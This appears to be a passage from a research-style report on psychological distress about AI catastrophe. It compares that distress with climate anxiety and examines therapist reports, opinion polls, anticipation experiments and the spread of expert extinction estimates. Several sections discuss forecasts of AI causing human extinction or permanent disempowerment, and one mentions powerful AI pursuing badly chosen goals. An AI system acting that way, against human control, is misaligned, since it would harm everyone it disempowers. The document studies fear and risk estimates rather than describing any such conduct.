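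Before someone acts on a forecast, a therapist or friend can ask what the person would lose if the forecast turned out to be wrong, and how easily they could reverse the decision. A student who takes a year's leave can usually come back, and a saver who stops her pension payments for six months can start them again. Someone who gets sterilised at 24 because he expects the world to end within ten years may want children at 35 and be unable to have them.

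## First evidence on AI doom distress: clinicians and polls

Nobody knows how many people are frightened enough of AI catastrophe to change their plans or need help. As of October 2026, the direct evidence consisted mainly of therapists' accounts in the press, opinion polls, and one survey of the audience at a public talk. The therapists describe real distress but can't say how common it is, and the polls mostly measure opinions rather than distress.

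### What therapists report

In September and October 2026, several American therapists told reporters that clients now raised AI regularly. Candice Thompson, who has practised for more than 17 years and mostly treats successful Silicon Valley technology employees, told the New York Times that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day. The Week quotes her as saying that in her "clinical lifetime" she has "never seen an existential threat like this". A longer version of the story in Asharq Al-Awsat says her clients worry about their careers as well as the future of humanity. Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI.

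Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, says that some of her clients are very enthusiastic about AI. Some software engineers who now ask AI to write their code told her that they had lost the most interesting part of their work, and parents feared that their children would stop thinking critically. These worries are closer to Marek's grief over his drawing than to his fear of dying before forty.

The nearest thing to a count comes from Rachel Wood, a therapist in Colorado Springs who travels the country teaching other therapists how people interact with AI. At a recent workshop in Oregon, she asked a group of psychologists whether clients brought them existential concerns about AI, and about half said yes. We can't tell from this what share of clients raised such concerns. If each psychologist had 25 clients, the share could be anywhere from 2%, if half the psychologists had each heard the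 concern from one client, to 50%, if they had heard it from every client.

Psychologists who attend a workshop on AI may be more likely than others to have clients who talk about it. "Existential" also may not have meant extinction. Wood says her clients' anxiety often comes with grief over irreversible change and how fast it is happening, and that many of them wonder what value they still offer as AI takes over human tasks.

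The most detailed case is the New Hampshire woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder mentioned earlier, a mother of three small children. She told the New York Times that her mind tricks her into believing that constantly thinking about a danger will keep her safe. She compared the thought to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her while she does other things. Her therapist helped her break the cycle by reminding her that some things are beyond her control. She also uses an app to ask elected officials for more safeguards on AI.

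Her case shows that forecasts of AI catastrophe can contribute to distress that takes over someone's day. It also suggests how this can happen, since she treats thinking as a form of protection. It can't show whether AI caused the episode or only gave an existing disorder a new subject. We also can't tell how much of the distress came from the forecasts, because AI-made sexual images had upset her too. One case also can't show whether fear led her to contact politicians or she would have done so anyway.

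Milder cases may be more typical. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026), by a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes a patient who said, half-smiling, that they had anxiety about AI. The patient felt a persistent unease about how fast the world was changing, but had no panic attacks or clinical anxiety. Blashki wrote in February that most people did not worry about an AI apocalypse day to day, though the fear surfaced when the news reported AI behaving unpredictably.

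Therapists may have heard more about catastrophe as the year went on. In January, Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian account of a CNBC report, reported that the New York psychologist Harvey Lieberman most often heard a fear of becoming useless. By the autumn, therapists were also mentioning the future of humanity. But the January report was about employees, and the later ones followed weeks of headlines about extinction. Reporters tend to quote therapists on an article's topic, so the change may partly reflect what reporters asked.

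### More concerned than excited

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise had happened by 2023, but among people aged 18 to 29 the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026.

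Journalists have used these figures as evidence of distress. Infobae, retelling a Washington Post report, says that AI anxiety has reached therapists' offices. It says the data confirm this, then gives the 52% figure. CBS News gave the figures for young adults in a report that began by discussing human extinction.

The question asks people to compare two feelings, so it can't show how strong either one is. A pensioner who finds chatbots mildly annoying and has no interest in them is more concerned than excited, while an engineer who lies awake worrying about extinction but loves her work might say she feels both equally. The question also concerns AI in daily life, which would naturally make people think of work, school and customer service before catastrophe.

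The rise among young adults might not mean that they have become more concerned. Suppose a student rates both his concern and his excitement about AI at 4 out of 10. If his excitement drops to 1 as the novelty wears off, he becomes more concerned than excited, though his concern hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened to many people. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell by 8 percentage points, from 19% to 11%. The share who felt both equally or gave no answer fell by the other 18 points of the 26-point rise, and most of those people were presumably somewhat concerned already.

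Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. In the June survey, 73% of adults under 30 thought that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. But people can expect these harms without being distressed about them.

Researchers have also measured symptoms in connection with AI use, but not with fear of AI. A 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, cited by Boston 25 News, surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that those who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. The study has little bearing on AI doom distress, since someone terrified of AI may refuse to use it.

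### Polls that mention extinction

Pollsters found considerable public concern about AI long before September 2026, although according to Infobae, fears of a superior intelligence had mostly been limited to specialists until then. In an early YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

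In a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, 36% were very or somewhat concerned about the same possibility, as were 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, MarketingProfs reports. The overall figure is ten points lower than in the early poll, but preceding questions can change how people answer, so this isn't firm evidence that concern fell.

Other polls are harder to interpret because of their wording. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults chose up to three things they thought "most likely to cause human extinction", and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change. A person who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still say what would be most likely to cause it. In another YouGov survey, 41% were at least somewhat concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

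The most informative poll compares what people expect from AI with their political priorities. In May and June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

The title goes too far. A woman who can't pay her rent may name housing and health care as her two issues and still be frightened of AI. Another voter may leave AI out because he thinks politicians can't do anything about it, which would be closer to despair than indifference. Still, if a quarter of voters were seriously afraid that AI would kill them, we would expect more than 6% to name it.

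About 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue (27% minus 25%). They make up roughly a third of the 6% who named AI, so most of that group probably had other reasons, such as jobs. A researcher who recruited people because they cared strongly about AI policy would therefore find many who weren't worried about extinction.

Some of the 27% may also say that extinction is likely whatever threat a pollster names. In the December 2025 poll described earlier, 25% of American adults said that extinction from climate change was likely. The two polls had different samples and probably different wording, so researchers would need to ask the same people about both threats to find out how much the groups overlap.

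### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University about the danger of extinction from AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

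About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Half of them worked outside universities, 15% were retired, and only four were undergraduates. Almost half had already heard or read a great deal about the subject or called themselves experts. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

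| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence in the estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. This somewhat supports the earlier concern that a newcomer to a group of people who fear AI might leave with a higher estimate, although a single evening with a persuasive author is different from a support group.

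The survey had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to give a higher number. It also excluded anyone who left early, perhaps because they were bored or upset. Soares co-wrote the paper, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study.

The estimates don't show how likely the audience thought a catastrophe really was, because of the assumption about companies. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 70% if companies carry on unimpeded and 10% if governments step in, and thinks both equally likely. Her overall estimate is

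0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask how anyone felt, which is the main gap for research on distress. A listener could have raised his estimate from 50% to 70% without becoming distressed, or kept it at 50% and gone home upset. The rise in confidence might matter too, if certainty turns anxiety into grief. Nobody contacted the audience again, so there is no way to tell from the survey whether the new estimates lasted even a week.

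A better version would take people who wanted to attend and randomly assign them to this talk or to one on another subject. Before the talk and a month later, researchers would ask how likely they thought AI catastrophe was, and about their fear, sleep and concentration. They could then see whether raising someone's estimate also makes them more distressed, which Jain's poll gives some reason to doubt.

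### Climate research at a similar stage

Research on climate distress also began with people describing it. Albrecht named solastalgia 17 years before the Climate Change Anxiety Scale appeared. The table pairs an example of each kind of climate study with its nearest AI equivalent.

| Kind of evidence | Climate distress | Distress about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand accounts | Upper Hunter residents, by 2003 | Therapists and clients in the press, 2026 |
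| Scale | Climate Change Anxiety Scale, 2020 | No validated scale |
| Large survey of feelings and daily life | Ten countries, 2021 | Polls of concern and expectation only |
| Test of the link with depression | American students, 2022 | Apparently none |
| Controlled trial of treatment | Sweden, 2023 | Apparently none |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Australia and New Zealand, 2024 | Apparently none |

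Early accounts can help researchers decide what to measure. One of Doherty's climate clients said she had developed "a phobia to my way of life", according to The Press Democrat's *Climate change enters the therapy room*. A questionnaire about only future disasters would have missed her anxiety about how she lived. Similarly, none of the ten reworded Hogg items would detect the New Hampshire woman's belief that thinking about AI keeps her safe, so researchers could add a question about it.

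Therapists' accounts are less reliable on causes and cures. Many clinicians thought that taking action would reduce climate anxiety, but the panel studies found almost no support for this. Therapists' explanations of distress about AI need similar testing. Sun traces her clients' existential dread to a loss of control and meaning, while Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Washington Post that so much uncertainty reminds people how little they can control. Both explanations are plausible, but neither therapist has measured whether clients who feel more in control are less afraid.

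In the easiest missing study, researchers would ask a random sample of therapists how many clients they saw last week, how many brought up human extinction from AI without being asked, and how many of those were struggling to sleep, work or study because of it. That would replace the range of 2% to 50% with a usable figure, though only for people in therapy. To learn about everyone else, researchers would need to survey the general population about symptoms and interview frightened people who have never sought help.

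It is probably too late to compare distress about AI catastrophe before and after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. The Harvard survey, Jain's poll and Pew's latest figures all predate the warning, so pollsters can repeat their questions to see whether opinions have changed, but nobody seems to have measured distress that summer. Researchers who start now can ask people how they felt then, though someone who is frightened today may not remember accurately how calm she was in June.

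## Timescale and agency: where the two threats differ

Climate change is already doing damage and is getting worse gradually, while many people who fear AI expect it to kill everyone at once or not at all. Most of them can also do even less about AI than about the climate. Research on anticipation suggests that both differences affect how people feel, but much of it studied people waiting a few seconds for an electric shock.

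### Why uncertainty makes people anxious

Grupe and Nitschke (2013), in *Uncertainty and Anticipation in Anxiety*, describe anxiety as a response to uncertainty about a possible future threat. People can prepare efficiently for a danger if they know how likely it is, when it will come and what it will be like. Without that knowledge, they may do too little or wear themselves out preparing for something that never happens. People with anxiety disorders tend to overestimate the threat, watch for it constantly, miss signs of safety, avoid finding out more and react strongly to uncertainty.

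Grupe and Nitschke give the example of two neighbours who hear banging outside at night. One goes downstairs, finds rubbish around the bins and decides it was a raccoon. The other locks his bedroom door, lies awake, and will be quicker to assume the worst next time. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so even a person with no anxiety disorder may stay as uncertain as the second neighbour.

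They also report a suggestion that anxiety and depression may both involve a feeling of having no control, but that anxious people are unsure whether the bad event will happen, while depressed people think it is unavoidable and lose hope. People who are unsure about the event but feel unable to control it may have a mixture of the two. That would fit the retired bus driver, who thinks AI might kill everyone and can't think of any way to prevent it.

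A person's feeling about a risk can also differ from their estimate of it. According to Grupe and Nitschke, highly anxious people tend to overestimate dangers when they answer in words such as "very likely", and the few studies that found no such bias asked for exact numbers. So a student might tell a pollster that the chance of AI catastrophe is 5% and still feel as if it were far higher.

*The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* points out that the model focuses on clinical anxiety and doesn't explicitly address why uncertainty makes people anxious. Experiments with electric shocks suggest some answers.

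### Waiting for a shock

*Major Depression Is Not Associated with Blunting of Aversive Responses* describes a common test with three kinds of 150-second period. In the first, people never get a shock. In the second, a shock can come only while a coloured shape is on the screen, and in the third it can come at any time. Researchers occasionally startle them and measure how hard they blink. Predictable threats produce brief fear, while unpredictable ones keep people on edge, according to *The ‘Threat of Scream’ paradigm*. The usual explanation is that in the second period people can relax when the shape is absent, because they know they are safe.

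Some climate dangers come with signals that the risk has eased. A family that lives beside a dry forest can relax when the autumn rain arrives. Someone who thinks AI could turn on humanity without warning has no similar time when they can relax.

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, asked 45 people to guess, 320 times, whether there was a snake under a rock on a screen. Every snake came with a painful shock to the hand, and the odds kept changing. People felt most stressed when they thought the chance of a shock was about 50%, and their pupils and sweat glands reacted in the same way. The researchers measured this uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a shock. It is 0.25 at 50%, but only 0.09 at either 10% or 90%.

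If fear of AI followed this formula, someone who raised their estimate of catastrophe from 50% to 70% would become slightly less stressed, since 0.7 × 0.3 (0.21) is less than 0.5 × 0.5 (0.25). This is hard to believe. Participants who were sure a shock was coming could brace for it because they knew they would survive, but nobody can brace for extinction. The experiment is probably a better guide to suspense than to overall distress, since a person who becomes certain of catastrophe may feel less suspense but more despair.

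### Forecasts with a date

Suppose a shock is certain to come at one of four moments, each equally likely. The chance that it comes at the first is 25%. As long as it hasn't come yet, the chance rises to 33% at the second, 50% at the third and 100% at the fourth. The chance that something happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet, is called the hazard rate. In *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance*, Holley, Varga and colleagues (2024) think it partly explains why people find uncertain timing so unpleasant.

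In one experiment, 42 people received shocks under two conditions. The shock tended to come early in a 30-second wait in one condition and late in the other. Participants could then earn a cent a second by waiting, or leave to avoid the shock. For the middle 20 seconds, the scheduled chance of a shock was the same in both conditions, but the hazard rate (the chance of a shock at a given moment if none had come yet) was higher in the early one. People left the early condition sooner and earned 17.8% less in it. They may have been following the hazard rate, or may simply have come to dislike the condition that usually hurt them sooner. They had no clock, so they could only guess how long they had waited.

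The hazard rate matters for fear of AI because people attach dates to their forecasts. For example, a man might put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at 70%, spread it evenly over those years, and think that humanity will be safe if it survives them.

| Safe years so far | Chance of catastrophe in the coming year | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 70% |
| 4 | 10% | 58% |
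| 7 | 14% | 41% |
| 9 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With each safe year, he has better reason to expect to survive, but the next year looks more dangerous than the last. If his fear follows the risk for the coming year, he will grow more frightened for most of the decade. Marek, the illustration student, also puts the risk at 70%, but over thirty years and at a steady 4% a year, so the passing of time alone shouldn't make him more afraid. A survey that asked only for their overall estimates would record the same answer for both men.

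Dread may also grow as a known date approaches. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013), people chose between sets of shocks at different times, up to about 15 minutes away. On average, they chose the later set only 29% of the time, and they often accepted extra shocks to get the pain over with. A longer wait made the prospect worse, but each added delay mattered less than the one before, which would happen if most of the dread came near the end. Choices about imagined dental appointments up to eight months away showed a similar pattern. But people who fear extinction have no reason to want it over with, because a delay gives them more years to live.

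### From minutes to years

The best evidence over a longer period concerns nuclear war, which would also be sudden and could kill a great many people. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, 2004) asked Finnish teenagers how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, and followed 626 of them for about five years. By then, 42% of those who had felt this fear at least weekly showed signs of a common mental disorder, compared with 24% of those who had never felt it. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for general anxiety.

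Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear may have contributed to these problems or may only have been a sign that a teenager was already vulnerable. They also measured fear only once, just before the Gulf War of 1991, so the study can't show whether it lasted.

The British study of people born in the early 1990s found almost no link between concern about the climate and later mental health. This may differ from the Finnish result because a sudden threat does more harm than a gradual one. It could just as well be because the Finns reported how often they felt afraid, while the Britons reported only how concerned they were.

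A German survey gives some reason to doubt that suddenness matters much. In *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) surveyed 3,091 adults roughly three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of nuclear war was associated with probable depression (odds ratio 1.22) about as strongly as fear of conventional war was (1.25). Many respondents probably had both fears, so the survey can't separate their effects very well.

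The theory of psychological distance offers another way to compare the two threats. An event can seem distant because it is far off in time, happens far away, happens to other people or may not happen at all. People tend to think about distant events more abstractly. For a young Briton, the worst of climate change may be decades off and hit other countries first, but he can be fairly sure that serious harm is coming. He may doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen, but think that if it does, it will come within ten years and reach his own home. Researchers can't use the theory to predict which threat will feel closer unless they know how much each kind of distance counts.

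A closer threat isn't necessarily harder to live with. The Irish primary school pupils mentioned earlier seemed to cope more easily with Covid than with climate change, perhaps because Covid felt closer. But Covid also came with rules that children could follow, such as washing their hands, and there are no such rules for AI catastrophe.

### Harm by degrees and harm at once

People get regular feedback on climate change. Scientists publish the global temperature every year, and each fraction of a degree of warming avoided spares some people a flood or a failed harvest. If campaigners miss a target of 1.5 degrees, they can still work to keep warming below 1.7.

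Progress is harder to see against a catastrophe that either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Suppose a campaign lowers the risk from AI from 10% to 9%. In 99 cases out of 100, the outcome would be the same without the campaign, and in the remaining case nobody would know it had made the difference. Its members could do an enormous amount of good without ever feeling that they had.

The contrast is not always this sharp. Climate change may have tipping points, such as a temperature beyond which an ice sheet keeps shrinking even if warming stops, and someone who thinks mostly about these may also see climate change as all or nothing. People could also lose control to AI gradually, as companies and governments hand over one decision after another. Someone who expects this can watch it happen and count each decision that people keep as a small success.

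Visible harm may also produce different emotions. Beattie describes a study of young adults in five countries that compared their reactions to climate change and to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Both made them feel concerned, sad and helpless, but anxiety was among the strongest reactions only to climate change, while disgust, outrage and anger were among the strongest to the wars. If AI causes harm gradually, people may become less anxious about it and more angry.

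### News, and dates that pass

If fear depends on forecasts, fear of AI should vary more from week to week than fear of climate change. A single announcement can shift someone's forecast for AI by years, while one hot month hardly changes a climate forecast. Researchers could test this by asking the same people every week how much they fear each threat.

Nuclear fear seems to have followed the news in this way in 2022. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports that Google searches for terms such as "nuclear war" peaked on the day Russia invaded Ukraine and again three days later, when Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on high alert. But the Czech students in the study who followed the war more closely were only slightly more afraid, perhaps because major news reaches even people who try to avoid it.

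Jacob Coxon's warning mentioned the end of the decade. If that date passes safely, people who took it as a deadline might feel relieved, choose a later date, or stop trusting those who warned them. Some loss of trust would be reasonable. Suppose Marek trusts two forecasters equally, one who gave a 50% chance of catastrophe by the date and one who gave 5%. They gave the safe outcome chances of 50% and 95%, so his trust in the gloomier one should fall from 50% to

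0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

If he had taken the 50% to mean that everyone would certainly die, he would probably feel deceived and lose much more trust than that. Before the date, researchers should therefore record what people think the forecasters said, because people may remember it differently afterwards.

### Feeling able to act

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out an action successfully. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can achieve its aims by acting together. Marek has high self-efficacy but low collective efficacy if he is confident that he can write a good letter to a politician but doubts that a million such letters would stop an AI company.

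In the climate studies described earlier, people who believed they could do something about the problem tended to do more but were not reliably calmer, and telling people that society could solve it barely increased their engagement. Persuading people that they can do something about AI might therefore make a few of them more active without making them less afraid.

People can control a threat by making it less likely or less harmful to themselves. Climate change allows a little of both. Living without a car saves 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, by the estimate quoted earlier. That is roughly one part in 17 billion of world emissions, but it adds to everyone else's savings. A person can also insulate her house or move somewhere cooler. Even under the threat of nuclear disaster, nearly a quarter of the Czech students had begun to prepare, such as by looking for shelters or storing food.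 These preparations don't help someone who expects extinction.

Few private acts make AI safer either, because a small number of companies and governments make the important decisions. Sherry Turkle has remarked, according to The Week, that action may feel futile, and this applies to both threats for different reasons. Climate action can feel futile because billions of people would have to change how they live, while action on AI can feel futile because most people have no influence over the few who decide. Steven Taylor, a clinical psychologist quoted by Beattie, describes a paralysis he calls "anxious passivity." It may be more common with AI than with the climate, though nobody seems to have compared them.

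One reply to Turkle is that so few decision-makers should be easier to influence. Cutting emissions means changing power stations, farms and vehicles worldwide, while slowing the most advanced AI might take agreement among a handful of companies and governments. An engineer who persuades one executive could achieve more than she would by cycling to work all her life. But competing companies may each refuse to stop unless the others do. And the bus driver, who has never met an executive, is unlikely to feel less helpless because somebody else has influence.

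### Routes open in 2026

People who wanted to do something about AI catastrophe in 2026 had several options:

- Employees of AI companies could sign open letters, or resign and explain why, as Coxon did. They probably had the most influence, and they risked their careers.
- Other people could protest outside the companies' offices. They would at least meet others who shared their fears, though they might see no result.
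- Americans could ask their state legislators for laws on AI. A bill passes or fails on a known date, so they would get clearer feedback than protesters do.
- Voters could support candidates who promised to regulate AI, but only at elections, and few voters ranked AI among their main concerns.
- Students could train for a career in AI safety. To anyone who expects catastrophe within three years, a four-year degree will seem too slow.

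No study appears to have measured whether any of these relieves distress about AI. Tveit and Valdez call action one of the best remedies for anxiety, but the AI study they mention found that including young people in decisions helped build trust, not that it reduced their anxiety. Climate research doesn't settle the question either, because the evidence that collective action protects people from depression comes from one small survey.

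The New Hampshire mother who used an app to ask officials for safeguards also told the New York Times that worrying about things she couldn't control would do no good, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That view is compatible with acting, since she can send a message without spending the rest of the day wondering whether it worked.

Researchers could test whether such messages help by working with a campaign for a state law. They would ask a random half of new volunteers to start writing to legislators immediately and the other half to start two months later. Just before the second group started, they would compare the two groups' fear, sleep and sense of efficacy. After the vote, they could survey everyone again to see whether the result affected the volunteers more than the writing had.

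## Expert agreement and whether distress is taken seriously

People who fear climate change can point out that nearly all climate scientists think humans are causing it. Researchers disagree much more about AI catastrophe, which some think is more likely than not and others think is almost impossible. This disagreement makes fear of AI easier to dismiss, but it also gives frightened people a legitimate reason for hope.

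### What climate scientists agree on

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found 97% to 99.9% agreement in the peer-reviewed literature that human activity is changing the climate. It adds that the latest full report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, expresses very high certainty about the harm. In a survey of IPCC authors, 88% called climate change a crisis.

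None of this implies that "humanity is doomed", as 55.7% of respondents in the ten-country youth survey said climate change made them think. A doctor can call a patient's condition a crisis and still expect her to live. The scientific consensus supports a student's expectation that warming will do serious harm, but it does not extend to expecting extinction.

### The end of a worst-case scenario

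Climate distress can be based on the worst of several possible futures, and in 2026 scientists retired one of the most frightening, a scenario called RCP8.5. Researchers created it in the early 2010s, when fossil fuel use was rising rapidly and renewable energy was still fairly expensive. It assumed extremely heavy coal burning and projected warming of 4.2 to 5.4 degrees Celsius by 2100, according to The New Republic's *Trump Twisted a Climate Debate Beyond Recognition*. The researchers always intended it as a "low-probability, high-risk" case, alongside several milder ones.

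In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) set out the scenarios that climate modellers will use next. Donald Trump then announced that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG". The IPCC doesn't create the scenarios, and the paper contains no such admission. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as in the old scenario "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

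Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance of 5 degrees of warming by 2100 and a 95% chance of 2.8 degrees. On average she expects

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2.8 = 2.91 degrees.

If she rules out the worst case, she expects 2.8 degrees of warming, which is hardly different from before. But if the prospect of 5 degrees kept her awake, she could reasonably sleep much better.

She shouldn't rule out extreme warming. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says warming could still exceed 4 degrees by 2100 under the new highest scenario, because scientists are uncertain how the climate system will respond. Van Vuuren and colleagues also call plausibility a subjective judgement, give no probabilities, and accept that the future may fall outside the range of their scenarios.

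In the same paper, even the lowest new scenario no longer stays below 1.5 degrees. "We are in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago," van Vuuren says in Harvey (2026), *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*.

The dispute continued into the autumn. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accused a journalist and a climate scientist of using the new high scenario to covertly bring RCP8.5 back into the debate. He also objected that they had called the new scenarios "forecasts". Van Vuuren, whose work they were discussing, agrees on that point and told The New Republic that scenarios "are not prediction machines". Someone who reads the worst scenario as a prediction will be more frightened than the scientists who wrote it intended.

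None of the scenarios could show that humanity is doomed, because they describe emissions and land use on the assumption that climate change does no damage. Other researchers work out the damage afterwards.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Many people underestimate how strongly climate scientists agree. In the 27-country experiment, 10,527 volunteers first estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and their average guess was about 12 percentage points too low. Većkalov and colleagues then showed each volunteer one of three messages at random. One said that 97% of climate scientists agree, another added that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, and the third was a control message. The table shows how much each consensus message changed people's answers compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

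| Outcome | 97% message | 97% and 88% message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus on human-caused climate change | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average person who read the 97% message perceived more consensus than about 68% of the control group but was more worried than only about 52%, assuming answers are roughly bell-shaped. The uncertainty range for the effect on worry (−0.01 to 0.10) includes zero, although the main analysis moderately favoured a small effect. A small effect on worry makes sense because people already thought about 85% of scientists agreed, and learning that the figure is 97% gives them little new to worry about.

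A teacher therefore has little reason to hide the consensus for fear of distressing a class. However, the volunteers were adults, mostly with university degrees, who answered right after reading one message.

Evidence of disagreement may matter more. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. Beliefs shifted along with the perceived consensus. Većkalov and colleagues cite research in which even slight dissent among scientists weakened such messages, and wonder whether 88% agreement is too low to persuade people that climate change is a crisis. If so, a consensus message about AI catastrophe is unlikely to work, because no estimate of its likelihood has close to 88% support.

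### How far AI experts disagree

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers gave a mean estimate of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

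The median had doubled since 2023, but the average had risen only from 16.2%, the 2023 figure that Kestin and Soares give for comparison with their Harvard audience. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when about half give 10% or more, a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median without a large change of opinion. The different wordings had already produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

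AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, but only about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they publish less. The answers also came about eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Another study seems to contradict this. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Both results can be true, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still think first of deepfakes, which are already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

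Professional forecasters have been less gloomy about extinction. A tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the spring of 2026, the institute later asked experts and forecasters about a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's people. Bloomberg relied on this research to conclude that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, though it called the odds worryingly high, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

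Individual estimates differ much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from current and former employees of AI companies. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Some thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, others said nobody knows enough to give a number, and three mathematics professors gave the highest estimates.

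| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| Earlier forecasting tournament | Extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
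| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |
| Three Swedish mathematicians | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | 60–80% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differed. Williams's 70% and the Harvard audience's estimates are for a scenario in which nobody steps in. The word "catastrophe" can also mean far less than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM reports that losses of over $100 billion were enough to count, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

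Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. It is hard to see why a machine that is better at every task would need another 56 years to do every job. This discrepancy matters for anyone making life plans based on the earlier date.

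### Agreement that the danger deserves attention

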